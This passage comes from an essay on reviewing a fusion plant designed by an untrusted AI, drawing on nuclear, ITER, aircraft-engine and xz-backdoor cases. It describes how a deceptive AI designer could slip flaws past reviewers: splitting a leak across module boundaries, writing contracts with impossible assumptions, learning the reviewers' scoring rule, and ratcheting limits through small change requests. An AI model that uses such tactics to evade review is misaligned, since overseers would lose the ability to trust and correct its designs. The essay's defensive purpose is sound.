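or about once in 8 million years. The calculation assumes that the battery fails by chance. If an untrusted designer specified a battery too weak for the job, the second factor would be close to 1 and the frequency would rise to about once in 8,500 years. The designer might raise the first factor as well, by making a leak more likely. So a reviewer who dismisses a combination because its parts rarely fail together is relying on an assumption that deception removes.

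The other team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, drew the systems as one network of components and used a computer to trace which failures could reach which equipment. The team reproduced the battery result only after Brookhaven had reported it and Livermore had changed an assumption about which loads the plant disconnects (Alesso, Altenbach and colleagues, 1986, *Digraph Matrix Analysis for Systems Interactions at Indian Point Unit 3*). But it also reported two other serious interactions. In one, a single valve left in the wrong position could disable all three emergency diesel generators if the plant also lost grid power.

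The test is encouraging because a search across systems found a serious flaw that earlier studies had missed. It also shows how much the results depend on the model. With the same plant and nearly the same documents, one wrong assumption hid the battery flaw from a method that could otherwise find it. Youngblood and colleagues stress that theirs was not a full study, and it left out human error, among other things. Both teams also relied heavily on the plant's own drawings, which they had no reason to distrust. If an untrusted designer had left a connection off the drawings, both methods would probably have missed it.

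### The regulator's decision in 1989

The NRC took a long time to decide what to do with this evidence. Its independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, first raised the issue in 1974. In *ACRS Comments on USI A-17* (1983), the committee said it was "perplexed and even disturbed" that NRC staff were still trying to establish whether the problem was significant. The committee wanted each plant to begin a practical study of its own interactions, even if the method relied heavily on judgement.

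The NRC's letter to all plant owners, *Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-17* (1989), recommends no further broad searches for adverse interactions between systems, because these searches had not proved cost-effective and could not guarantee finding every interaction. A full search of one plant took a lot of time and money, and even then the staff had no great confidence that it would uncover most of them. The staff expected adverse interactions to keep happening.

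The NRC instead relied on narrower measures, in which plant owners would look for internal flooding as part of a wider examination of each plant and keep learning from mishaps elsewhere. According to the NRC's *Minutes of CRGR Meeting Number 163* (1989), an earlier proposal would have made owners certify that they had analysed flooding, but the final package contained no new requirements.

For plants designed by people this was a defensible choice. Honest mistakes tend to recur, so a flood at one plant is a useful warning to the others. That reasoning is weaker for a new kind of plant, which has no others of its kind to learn from, and weaker still if the designer knows the published list of past mishaps and can avoid everything on it. The judgement about cost might also change, since the NRC was weighing the cost of a search against accidents that required several pieces of bad luck. The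 staff could not promise to find most of the interactions even when nobody had tried to hide them, so reviewers of an untrusted design shouldn't promise to find hidden ones.

### The xz backdoor

Deliberate cases are harder to find, partly because the successful ones stay hidden. One well-documented case involves xz, a file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to the project and became one of the people in charge of it. In early 2024, two new releases contained a hidden backdoor that could have let its maker run commands on many of the world's servers.

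Volunteers who review such a project mostly read its source code. The attacker disguised the harmful part as sample data for testing the program, which looks like meaningless bytes that nobody expects to read. A few extra lines in the instructions for building the program extracted it and put it into the finished product. Those lines were in the packaged release but missing from the public collection of source code, so even a careful reader of that collection would not have seen them.

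The backdoor also crossed a boundary between projects. Its target was a separate program that lets people log in to a server remotely. That program doesn't use xz itself, but several Linux distributors had made changes that caused it to load xz's code indirectly. Because xz is a compression tool, the people working on each program had little reason to think about the other.

In the terms used for the plant, the attacker combined a dull label with a component outside every reviewer's block. The attacker used boundaries that the reviewers already followed by habit. An untrusted designer could exploit habits in the same way even if the reviewers drew up the table of modules themselves. Reviewers can apply one precaution from this case directly by checking that the files they approve are the ones the builders will use.

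People know about the xz attack because it failed, so this single case can't be used to estimate how often such attempts happen or succeed. The attacker was presumably human and needed years to win the other developers' trust. An AI that designs a whole plant would control all the documents from the first day. But the xz attacker could choose one weakly staffed project out of thousands, while the plant's designer has to get past reviewers who already suspect it.

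Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He published his findings in March 2024, before the backdoored releases had reached most servers. No code review had caught the backdoor. Freund could detect it this way because the program was already running and was easy to measure. A fusion plant doesn't run until it is built, so its reviewers would have to look for similar anomalies in independent simulations and tests of real components.

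## Writing interface specifications before detailed design

Andres Freund noticed the xz backdoor because he knew roughly how long a login should take. Nobody has such experience with a plant that doesn't exist yet, so its reviewers have to write down what they expect. An *interface specification* is a written limit on what may pass between two pieces of the plant, in normal running and in failure. If the reviewers set these limits before the designer works out the details, they can check each piece against ones the designer didn't choose.

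### The procedure

The reviewers write the specifications themselves because whoever writes them decides which connections get a limit, and an untrusted designer would leave out any connection it meant to exploit. The designer can supply figures and object to a limit it cannot meet.

The reviewers can start as soon as they have an outline of the plant, such as the list of 25 components and a rough diagram of how energy and fuel move between them. For every pair of components, they check whether mass, heat, force, electric current, radiation, signals or people pass between the two. Space engineers have similar checklists. ECSS (2015), a European standard on managing interfaces in space projects, includes a table that matches kinds of interface with engineering disciplines. The reviewers then repeat the check for failures such as a burst pipe, a stuck sensor or a power cut, since a connection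 that normally carries almost nothing may carry a great deal when something breaks.

The plant has 300 pairs of components, each with seven kinds of flow in two conditions, which makes 4,200 entries. Most will be "none", and one reason will often cover many of them. Using the designer's five modules instead would take only 140 entries, but would set no limits on anything inside a module.

The reviewers fix the limits before detailed design begins, and they keep the master copy. Anyone may then request a change, but the reviewers of every affected piece must agree to it. NASA's *Interface Management* similarly requires unanimous approval where an interface needs approval from all sides. An untrusted designer shouldn't have a vote, because it could then block any attempt to tighten a limit. *Interface Management* also calls for a record of the reasons and assumptions behind each decision. That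 record should also list every analysis that used the old limit, and someone should redo those analyses before the change takes effect. Some of the safety assessments that depended on Boeing's MCAS never accounted for changes to the system.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

A limit on one piece usually depends on its neighbours. A heat exchanger can keep the steam clean only if the coolant doesn't bring in too much tritium. Computer scientists write this kind of conditional requirement as an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair (A, G) where A is an assumption about the surroundings and G is what the piece guarantees if A holds. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023), a paper on systems that respond continuously to their environment, reduces the question of whether a system can fulfil such a contract to a single formula, A → G ("if A, then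 G").

Three contracts would cover the tritium route in the example plant.

| Piece | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket coolant loop | Tritium extraction works at its stated rate | Tritium pressure in the coolant stays below a stated value |
| Heat exchanger | Tritium pressure in the coolant stays below that value | At most 0.8 milligrams of tritium a day reach the steam |
| Turbine hall | At most 0.8 milligrams of tritium a day reach the steam | Ordinary ventilation keeps releases within the site's limit |

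The whole is safe only if, for each assumption, some other piece's guarantee *discharges* it, meaning makes it true. The numbers must also match. If the heat exchanger guaranteed 5 milligrams a day, the turbine hall's assumption would remain open. One assumption in this table is still open, because tritium extraction needs its own contract. Software can do some of this bookkeeping. *Pacti* (2023) describes a way to represent contracts so that a computer can combine those of several components into one for the whole system.

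According to *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), however, a state satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or if the state lies outside the assumption. A designer could exploit this by writing a heat exchanger contract that assumes the coolant contains no tritium. That is never true in a fusion plant, so the heat exchanger would fulfil its contract however much it leaked. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls a set of components incompatible if at least one of their assumptions fails in every possible environment. Reviewers should check that each assumption can be true before they look for the guarantee that ensures it.

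Circular contracts are harder to spot. For example, the electrical distribution system might need cooling water for its equipment, while the cooling water system needs electricity to run its pumps.

| Piece | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical distribution | Cooling water flows | The pumps have power |
| Cooling water | The pumps have power | Cooling water flows |

Each assumption appears as a guarantee in the other row, so a reviewer who ticks them off will find nothing missing. If W stands for "cooling water flows" and P for "the pumps have power", the contracts are W → P and P → W. Both are true when everything works, but they are also true in a total blackout, because a contract holds whenever its assumption is false. Together they prove only that the two systems work or fail together.

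To break the circle, the reviewers need a fact from outside it, such as a battery that can run the pumps for an hour without any cooling. They can also argue from timing. If both systems are running at the start, and each keeps going for ten minutes after the other stops, neither system's dependence on the other can cause the first stoppage. But this argument fails if something else, such as a fire, stops one of them for longer than ten minutes.

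If no chain of assumptions forms a circle, the reviewers can order the pieces so that each relies only on earlier ones, and then prove the guarantees one at a time. Fettke and Reisig follow this pattern in their proof about the refund department, which runs from the receipt of a claim to the decision. A short program can find every circle in a list of contracts, even one that passes through ten pieces, as long as the contracts always use the same words for the same thing, which is another reason for the reviewers to write them.

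### The entry for the heat exchanger

The tritium limit comes from the part of the plant that relies on it. The turbine hall can remain a conventional building only while the steam system holds too little tritium to count as nuclear equipment. For DEMO, Narcisi and colleagues calculate that the coolant water may contain 2 curies of tritium per kilogram if 0.17 kilograms of it leak into the steam system each hour. (The curie is an older unit of radioactivity.) That leak would carry

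2 × 0.17 × 24 ≈ 8.2 curies a day,

or about 0.85 milligrams of tritium. The example plant uses helium instead of water as its coolant, but what matters to the classification is how much tritium reaches the steam. For a steam system like DEMO's, a limit of 0.8 milligrams a day is therefore reasonable. It also leaves 1.2 milligrams of DEMO's daily emissions limit for all other sources.

The full entry might look like this. The figures other than 0.8 milligrams are invented.

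| What crosses | Normal running | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tritium, by any route | At most 0.8 milligrams a day into the steam | At most 5 milligrams from any one event |
| Heat | 1 gigawatt, within 5% | The exchanger survives a sudden stop of the turbine |
| Force | Pipe loads stay within what the supports can carry | A burst steam pipe does not break a coolant pipe |
| Current | None | None |
| Radiation | The steam side needs no shielding | The same |
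| Signals | A tritium monitor on the steam side reports to the control room | A dead monitor sets off an alarm |
| People | Staff may open the steam side without protective suits | Nobody enters until the monitor shows a safe level |

The words "by any route" are there because Taylor and Cortes warn that small tube leaks and seepage through the metal can contaminate the water side even when the coolant is a gas.

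Suppose the designer submits the heat exchanger that leaks 150 milligrams a day. Its reviewer takes the area, thickness and temperature of the metal from the design and the tritium pressure from the coolant's contract. The formula for seepage then gives 150 milligrams, almost 190 times the limit. The reviewer doesn't need to know about the turbine hall or its ventilation. The flaw used to cross a boundary, but now it is a violation in a single component. With a detection rate of 60%, the chance of finding it rises from zero to 60%, and it may well be higher because the reviewer knows exactly which number to calculate.

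The same formula helps the reviewer judge the designer's reply. The leak depends on the square root of the tritium pressure, so cutting the leak 190-fold by removing tritium from the coolant would mean cutting the pressure about 35,000-fold (if the formula still holds at such low pressures). A promise of slightly better tritium extraction would not be credible. A coating on the tubes is more promising. Hattab and colleagues assume one that reduces the leak 1,000-fold and also test one that reduces it only 100-fold. In the example plant, the stronger coating would cut the leak to 0.15 milligrams a day, but the weaker one would leave 1.5 milligrams, which still breaks the limit.

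The failure column matters just as much, because a swing in temperature or pressure could destroy the oxide film that Fuetterer and colleagues relied on to keep the leak small. If the leak then jumped to 150 milligrams a day, it would reach the 5-milligram limit in 48 minutes. The designer would have to show that the plant can detect the change and shut off the heat exchanger within that time.

Written limits can also expose disagreements between honest engineers. Hattab and colleagues, who include Narcisi, assume a leak of about 1.4 kilograms an hour into DEMO's steam system, eight times the figure in the earlier study. Both teams based their figures on experience with fission plants because DEMO has no leak data. At the tritium concentration in the later study, such a leak would carry about 6 milligrams of tritium a day, seven times as much as the earlier study could allow. Each figure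 is reasonable in its own paper, but with a shared specification, someone would have had to choose between them.

### Interface control at ITER

Large projects already do much of this. Chiocchio and Kuehn, in *Integrated Systems Engineering Approach to Manage the Installation and Start Up*, describe the method at ITER, which has 32 major systems, around 10 million parts and thousands of interfaces. Each pair of systems that meet has an interface control document. Within it, a separate sheet for each interface records:

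- what the other system must do
- how well it must do it, for example at what pressure or temperature
- which codes, standards and design rules apply
- the physical details at the boundary, such as materials, dimensions and tolerances
- whether the entry is a draft, accepted or approved.

These headings suit people who want their systems to fit together. None is specifically for unintended flows, so an engineer could fill in every heading correctly for a heat exchanger without mentioning tritium.

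ITER has also had a well-documented failure at an interface. Welders must join the nine sectors of its vacuum vessel with automatic equipment that needs very accurate edges. *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, by Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, reports that the first three sectors delivered had edges outside the specified tolerances. In places the welding head would have hit the sector. According to Noh's 2025 conference presentation, the manufacturers had machined the edges on smaller segments before welding those segments together, and had not allowed for the metal shrinking as it cooled. The ITER Organization's *Vacuum vessel repair* explains that all nine sectors had the problem to some degree because the Korean and European suppliers used the same welding techniques.

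The tolerances were specified, but a later manufacturing step broke them. Because the limit was a number, the misfit was plain once someone measured it. Noh and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should machine such edges at the final stage. A reviewer of any interface limit could ask which later steps might break it, and plan a check after the last of them.

The project first looked for a way around the problem. In February 2022, Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, described the deviations as limited and expected to deal with them by adjusting the robotic welding. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, had forbidden ITER to weld the first two sectors together without its approval, because that step is practically irreversible. ASN did not approve, because it had concerns about the misfit, the building's concrete base and radiation protection, and it asked for a new file with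 the finalised design. Later that year, engineers also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the vessel's thermal shield. ITER took the first assembled module apart to repair the joints and the pipes, with an expected delay of about three years. Nobody can say how much of that delay the joints alone would have caused, but the case shows the value of an outside body that can stop an irreversible step while the project still hopes to proceed despite a violation.

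### Flows that nobody listed

A designer who has read the specifications knows which flows the reviewers thought of and can look for one they missed. A blank entry would be a good place to hide a flaw if it meant "no limit". The reviewers therefore need a rule that a blank means "negligible" and that the designer has to prove the flow is negligible, with a calculation or test the reviewers can repeat.

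The rule also needs to cover pieces missing from the list, such as the compressed air in the example plant. Reviewers can go around the outside of each component and account for every pipe, cable and opening. ITER has computer models that would help, because they show only the space each system occupies and its main interfaces. An air pipe at the tritium storage that leads to no listed component would then need an explanation. The designer can't leave the pipe off the drawings, because then nobody would build it. But seeping gas, heat and magnetic fields can spread without a pipe, so reviewers depend on calculations and tests for those.

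The proof would take one person about two and a half years, at an hour to check each of the 4,200 entries. Reviewers can save time by accepting one argument for a whole group of entries, but each shortcut gives the designer a little more room to hide something. They also have to keep the paperwork short. According to a NASA training manual on interface control, the technical information needed rarely made up more than half of an interface control document. The rest wastes money in any project, and an untrusted designer could also use it to hide an assumption.

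Reviewers also need to define "negligible" with a number, and small flows can add up. If they ignored any tritium flow below 0.01 milligrams a day, 300 such flows could together release nearly 3 milligrams a day, more than DEMO's whole limit. *Managing Complexity in Highly Coupled First-of-a-Kind Megaprojects*, an essay on ITER from Les Rencontres Économiques, points out that interfaces there rarely link only two systems, and that a change in one can affect many. Limits set for pairs of systems can miss such effects. *Challenges in Design Integration* (Chiocchio, 2011) describes how ITER deals with some of them by centrally managing certain totals, including the heat in each room, the weight on the floors and the plant's electricity demand. Reviewers of the example plant should add a total for tritium, and someone has to keep it up to date.

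The rule works only for the kinds of flow on the list. A stray magnetic field from the coils might jam a motor in another building system. The field could be listed under force, current or radiation, so each specialist might leave it to the others. (ITER's room database includes magnetic field maps.) An "anything else" row may prompt someone to think of such a case, but no designer can prove that a flow nobody has imagined is negligible.

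### Designs that don't fit the specification

Limits written early may turn out to be wrong, especially for a new kind of plant. The designer may find a better layout that breaks several of them, or the reviewers may have set a limit that no real material can meet. ITER had this problem for years. By 2011 the magnets and the vacuum vessel had passed their final design reviews, while the blanket had only just finished its conceptual stage. The buildings were also far ahead of most of the equipment they would hold. Their walls contain so much steel reinforcement that engineers had to fix where every opening would go before construction, and Chiocchio warned that late adjustments would be very expensive.

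Engineers usually specify interfaces in stages. At ITER, they identify the interfaces during conceptual design, agree on the main values during preliminary design, and complete the details after that. For the heat exchanger, the reviewers might begin by stating only that tritium can cross it and that the amount must be limited. They would set the limit at 0.8 milligrams once they knew the coolant and the size of the steam system, and decide where to put the monitor after that. They would log every change.

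Staging takes time, because the designer must wait for the reviewers at the end of each stage. If the reviewers leave too much work for later, that work costs more to do. According to the ITER Organization, ITER formed a team in 2018, with a core of about eighty people, that went through the buildings area by area and resolved problems between systems before large-scale installation began.

Each stage also gives an untrusted designer another chance to ask for a looser limit. By the time Chiocchio and Kuehn wrote, ITER had processed about 175 requests for changes to the project, and a reviewer with that many requests will tend to judge each one on its own. Suppose the designer asks ten times to raise the heat exchanger's tritium limit by 10%, each time with a plausible reason. If the reviewers approved every request, the limit would grow from 0.8 to about 2.1 milligrams a day, which is more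 than all of DEMO may emit. The log prevents this only if the reviewers compare each request with the original limit as well as the latest one.

The reviewers could avoid many requests by setting generous limits from the start. The essay from Les Rencontres Économiques recommends larger margins for newer systems, because small surprises otherwise force repeated redesigns, but it warns that too much margin leads to complacency. An untrusted designer could also use any gap between what the plant needs and what the specification allows to hide a flaw that breaks no limit. It is probably better to allow generous margins for pipe positions, floor space and the like, where genuine surprises are common, and to keep the limits on tritium and other hazards tight, even if that means handling more requests.

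## How reviewers can draw their own boundaries

Written limits catch a flaw only if it breaks one of them, so it still matters which components share a block. Reviewers can decide how to group components using a *dependency matrix*, a table that lists the plant's components along both the rows and the columns, with a mark wherever two are physically linked. Engineers have used such tables since the 1980s to plan complicated projects.

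### The procedure

1. List the components along both sides of the table.
2. Mark every pair with a physical link between them, and give each link points for the harm that could cross it.
3. Set a maximum size for each block.
4. Take any grouping and add up the points of all the links that run between different blocks. This total is the grouping's score, and lower is better.
5. Swap two components between blocks and keep the swap if the score falls. Repeat until no swap helps, then start again from a different grouping, because a search like this can get stuck.
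6. Compare the best grouping with the designer's modules, and ask about every component that has moved.

Without a size limit, the best score would always go to a single block that contained the whole plant.

When a component moves from one module to another, reviewers can ask why, but the move alone isn't evidence of deception. There can be good reasons for putting the same component in either module, as in the heat exchanger example.

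### Links that engine designers left unattended

The score counts links between blocks because people tend to neglect them. The best evidence for this is *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004), which studied how Pratt & Whitney developed the PW4098, a large aircraft engine. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, and a separate team designed each component.

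The researchers first asked experts on the engine which components depended on which others. The experts rated five kinds of dependency (spatial, structural, material, energy and information) from −2 to +2, with negative numbers for harmful effects. The researchers then added up the ratings, ignoring the signs, so an unwanted vibration counted as much as a necessary flow of air. They identified 569 interfaces and classed 250 of them as strong.

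Next, Sosa and colleagues asked the teams who had given them technical information during detailed design. They counted an interface as unattended if one component depended on another but its team reported no direct exchange with the other team. Of the interfaces, 220 (39%) were unattended. Their online supplement breaks the figures down.

| Interfaces | Number | Share that teams attended to |
|---|---|---|
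| Within one system | 231 | 81% |
| Between systems | 338 | 48% |
| Between systems, strong | 115 | 54% |
| Between systems, weak | 223 | 45% |
| Between two modular systems | 110 | 36% |

In a *modular* system, most outside links go to a few neighbouring systems. Six of the eight systems were modular, and the other two, including the one for external pipes and controls, had links throughout the engine. The systems with the tidiest boundaries therefore had the most neglected links to other systems.

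Teams did not reliably notice even the important links. The gap between 54% and 45% is small enough to be chance, and engineers later confirmed that they had mistaken many strong links between systems for weak ones. Two of these oversights were expensive. One overloaded parts in early tests, which forced a redesign. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody found it until engines were in service.

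Written requirements did not fully solve the problem either. Pratt & Whitney had a document that set out each component's requirements and was meant to get teams talking. In two cases, teams followed it and saw no need to meet. Sosa and colleagues report that a meeting would have revealed loads between the teams' components that were missing from the document.

The study covered design teams rather than reviewers, and only one engine. Some teams may also have got what they needed through a third team. Links and conversations both cluster inside systems, and after allowing for that, the researchers found that conversations followed links more closely across boundaries than within them. They still advise managers to expect more neglected links across boundaries, and the unadjusted percentages matter most for a reviewer.

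### Regrouping eight components

The matrix below covers eight components of the example plant, in the order of the designer's modules. A link gets three points if it could carry radioactive material or if a protective system needs it to work, and one point otherwise. The designer's documents show ten of the links. The reviewers found the three with a star. (The links and points are illustrative.)

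| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Coil power supplies | – | 3 | | | | | 1 | 1* |
| 2 Quench protection | 3 | – | | | | | 3 | |
| 3 Blanket coolant loop | | | – | 3 | 3 | 3* | 1 | |
| 4 Tritium extraction | | | 3 | – | | | 3 | |
| 5 Heat exchanger | | | 3 | | – | 3* | | |
| 6 Ventilation | | | 3* | | 3* | – | 1 | 1 |
| 7 Electrical distribution | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | | 1 | – | 1 |
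| 8 Cooling water | 1* | | | | | 1 | 1 | – |

The designer's modules divide these components into groups of two, two, one and three. The reviewers use the same group sizes, so they can't improve the score just by making the groups bigger.

| | Designer's modules | Reviewers' blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1+2, 3+4, 5, 6+7+8 | 3+5+6, 1+2, 4+7, 8 |
| Pairs of components inside a group | 5 | 5 |
| Links between groups | 8 | 8 |
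| Three-point links between groups | 5 | 2 |
| Score | 18 | 12 |

No grouping with these sizes scores lower than 12. The reviewers' blocks put the coolant loop, the heat exchanger and the ventilation together, so one team can see the whole tritium leak. Simply counting links would not have shown the improvement, since both groupings leave eight links outside the blocks.

The improvement also depends on the three links that the reviewers found. Both groupings score 11 on the designer's ten links alone. If the reviewers had searched for the best grouping using only those ten, they would have found one that scores 9 but puts the ventilation with the cooling water and apart from the heat exchanger. That grouping would still have hidden the leak, even though the reviewers had drawn the boundaries themselves.

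Components that connect to nearly everything remain a known problem because they don't fit well in any block. For example, the electrical distribution system supplies both quench protection and tritium extraction, but no block contains all three. Pratt & Whitney had six extra teams with no component of their own, whose job was to make sure the engine worked as a whole. Reviewers could similarly ask one team to follow each shared service, such as electricity or cooling water, to everything that depends on it.

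### Rebuilding the list of components and links

Sosa and colleagues identified links by interviewing the people who knew the engine best. For an AI-designed plant, the equivalent would be to ask the AI, which is no use if it might be hiding something. Even the honest engine experts missed some interfaces. In 74 cases, one team had sought information from another although the experts had listed no interface between their components. Twenty-five of those cases involved two modular systems, and many of these turned out to be real interfaces.

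Reviewers can do better by starting from the files that the builders will use, which have to show every part. The design must be frozen first so that reviewers have a fixed set of files. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation already has a similar requirement. According to its *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), an applicant must list all the documents that define the design and freeze the list on an agreed date, and the safety case must match the listed design exactly.

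The three-dimensional model gives the position of every solid part. Software can use it to list which parts touch, which share a room and which stand under a pipe. In the example, the list shows reviewers that coolant pipes run through the turbine hall and that a cooling-water pipe passes above the coil power supplies.

The reviewers trace every line in the piping and wiring drawings to both ends and ignore the labels. This would expose the plant's missing compressed air system, because the air lines from the tritium valves and the cooling-water valves would lead back to the same compressor. The bill of materials provides a further check because it lists everything the builders must buy, even a compressor that no module includes. Any part that appears in only one of the bill and the model needs an explanation.

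Some components affect each other without a pipe or wire between them, so reviewers also need their own simulation to find these links. They change one component at a time and record which others respond. For example, they could raise the tritium pressure in the coolant and see whether tritium appears in the air of the turbine hall. This test works only if the simulation includes seepage through metal. ONR may also run its own analysis of selected parts of a design, even if it finds no fault with the applicant's.

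Control software is harder to trace. A wiring drawing may show 20 components on one data network, but only the software determines which of them affect each other. Reviewers would need the code and a list of the messages it sends.

If reviewers find an item that is on no list, they should give it its own row in the matrix and place it in a block. Until they know what it does, they can give it a three-point link to every other component. This deliberately pessimistic scoring makes the unexplained item hard to ignore and removes the advantage the designer would otherwise gain by leaving it off the lists.

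The designer has also decided what counts as one component, and that is harder to undo. "Cooling water" could be two systems that share a header, as at Calvert Cliffs, but a matrix with a single row for it wouldn't show the shared pipe. Listing every part separately isn't practical, because a plant with 10 million parts, like ITER, has about 50 trillion pairs of parts. A simple physical rule, such as treating everything between two shut-off valves as one component, would give the designer less say over what counts as a component. But that rule assumes the plant has recognisable valves and pipes, which a very unusual design might not.

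### How regulators divide a design

A regulator can let applicants organise their documents as they like and still divide its own review differently. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does this in its Generic Design Assessment, a voluntary review of a reactor design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. ONR is flexible about the structure of the safety case, provided that a reader can follow each claim through the argument to the evidence. It then assesses the design under 20 topics of its own. Some follow engineering specialties, such as chemistry and civil engineering, while others cut across the whole plant, including human factors and internal hazards such as fires and floods.

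ONR also considers cases where the applicant's boundary leaves something out, such as a request to review only one of a plant's several reactor modules, without the interactions between them. ONR may agree to assess that module in full, but it will not issue its highest form of approval unless the assessment includes the interactions. Reviewers of an untrusted design could adopt the same rule.

In the United States, NRC staff review conventional water-cooled reactors using a Standard Review Plan. Its 19 chapters match the format the agency recommends for an applicant's safety report, and the regulations have long required applicants to explain where their design departs from the plan's criteria. The regulator's division therefore shapes the application as well as the review. Many chapters cover a system or group of systems, such as the reactor coolant system or electric power, though others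 cover accidents and human factors across the plant. Reviewers who divide a plant by system can miss the kind of interaction that Murphy and colleagues collected, even if the regulator drew the boundaries. The surrounding rules may soon change, since the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

Part 53, another US licensing route, took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC issued these optional rules for fission reactors in March. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, they give developers more freedom to design new kinds of systems and tailor their safety cases. That makes it easier for a designer to build the safety case around its own modules, but the NRC's staff don't have to divide the design the same way when they review it.

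The example plant would come under different rules, which the NRC proposed on 26 February 2026 but has not yet finalized. The NRC took comments until 27 May and was still working on the rule in August, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). CATF, an environmental group, does not expect a final version until 2027. Tennessee has had its own fusion rule since June 2026, and states that have taken over such licensing from the NRC oversee about 90% of the country's licensed nuclear materials. The reviewer of a fusion plant may therefore be a state radiation office.

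The proposal would license a fusion plant for the radioactive material it holds and makes, much as the NRC licenses industrial users of radioactive sources. Under NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), an application would have to describe, among other things:

- who is responsible for radiation safety, with what authority and qualifications
- the training of staff
- the plan for inspecting and maintaining the machine
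- the method for keeping an inventory of radioactive material.

These four requirements cover subjects that an applicant must address, but they don't specify how to divide the machine into subsystems. Orrick's *NRC Proposed Fusion Rule Further Clarifies Path for Commercial Deployment* (2026) notes that the proposal focuses on radioactive materials rather than the machine as a complex engineered system.

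There are good reasons for a lighter approach, since a fusion reaction stops by itself when something goes wrong and the NRC expects credible accidents at near-term machines to expose people off the site to only low doses. But that expectation concerns fusion machines in general, and an untrusted designer could have made this one an exception. The NRC's existing rules let it demand any further information it needs to evaluate an application, so a reviewer could request the files for a dependency matrix, though none of the four items above would prompt that request.

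### The costs of redrawing the boundaries

When the reviewers regroup the subsystems, they lose some of the knowledge reflected in the designer's grouping. The designer put the coolant loop and tritium extraction in the same module because the loop determines how much tritium must be removed. The reviewers' blocks separate them. Regrouping also requires the team reviewing the coolant loop, heat exchanger and ventilation to understand nuclear fuel, heat transfer and air handling. If people with that expertise are hard to find, the detection rate may fall.

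New boundaries also create new interfaces to check. In the example, four links that were inside a module now run between blocks. The designer probably wrote no interface documents for them, because they crossed no boundary in its own division of the plant. This adds little work if the reviewers have already written limits for every pair of components. If they wrote limits only between modules, they have to write four new sets after the design is finished, when changes are expensive.

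Reviewers could avoid some of these losses by reviewing the plant twice, once in the designer's modules and once in their own blocks. Together, the two groupings leave only four of the 13 links uncovered, worth six points. But a second review takes about as much work as the first, and on a full plant the budget may not cover both.

Assigning points also takes judgement. If reviewers take the designer's word that a link is harmless, they will give it one point, and it may end up between two blocks. The engineers at Pratt & Whitney underrated links even though no one was trying to mislead them. Reviewers should base the points on their own calculations where they can, and check whether the best grouping changes when they vary the doubtful points.

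Another weakness of a fixed scheme is that the designer can learn it. ONR's topics and the Standard Review Plan are public, and ONR tells applicants which parts of the safety case it intends to sample. This helps applicants prepare, but it also shows a dishonest one where to be careful. A dependency matrix has the same problem if the method is predictable, because an AI that knows the scoring rule can run the search on its own design, see where the boundaries will fall, and put a flaw across one of them.

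The reviewers can also use a grouping that is slightly worse than the best. In the example, five other groupings score 14, two points worse than the best one. Three of them keep the tritium leak inside one block, and two split it. If the reviewers choose unpredictably among all six after the design freeze, the designer can't know in advance whether one team will see the whole leak.

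## Novel designs that only the designer has words for

Every grouping in the eight-component example starts from the designer's list. Reviewers can add missing items and links to it, which is usually enough for a turbine or a water pipe because they recognise such things themselves. But an AI may also design things that engineers have no word for. Reviewers then have only the designer's name for the thing and its account of what the thing does, and moving the thing from one block to another teaches them nothing new about it.

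Suppose the designer had replaced the heat exchanger and the thermal store with a single mass of metal full of irregular channels, and called it a "passive buffer". "Passive" implies that it works without power or control signals, and "buffer" that it evens out a flow and returns what it takes in. Nobody has tested either claim, but a reviewer who accepts the name will probably score the object's links as harmless in a dependency matrix, and the search may then put it in a different block from the ventilation. If the documents cover only the heat passing through the buffer, every regrouping will leave out the tritium.

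### Designs without familiar parts

Even a very small machine can lack familiar parts. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using 100 cells in a corner of the chip and no clock. The program started with 50 random circuits, tested each on the real chip and bred new ones from the best. After 5,000 generations the circuit appeared to work perfectly.

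Thompson then looked for cells he could fix at a constant value without changing the circuit's behaviour. Most of the cells were unnecessary, but some that mattered had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit, although no other cell received that cell's output. He could only guess at the cause, which may have been the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

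Engineers who probed the circuit later found that these cells sit on or beside the paths of important signals and affect their timing. They also worked out how most of the circuit turns a brief oscillation into a steady output. But they never found out how it measures the length of a pulse. The circuit is inactive during the pulse, yet it gives the right answer within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse ending. The effect disappeared in simulation and when they rebuilt the circuit from separate chips. They could still tell that a slowly developing fault is very unlikely, because every pulse returns the whole circuit to the same fixed state. So people can sometimes establish that a design is safe in one respect without fully understanding it.

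Human engineers rarely produce such circuits. Thompson explains that they break a system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at every level. His program didn't have to work this way. Block-by-block review works best on designs made as humans make them, and an AI designer need not follow that method unless someone requires it.

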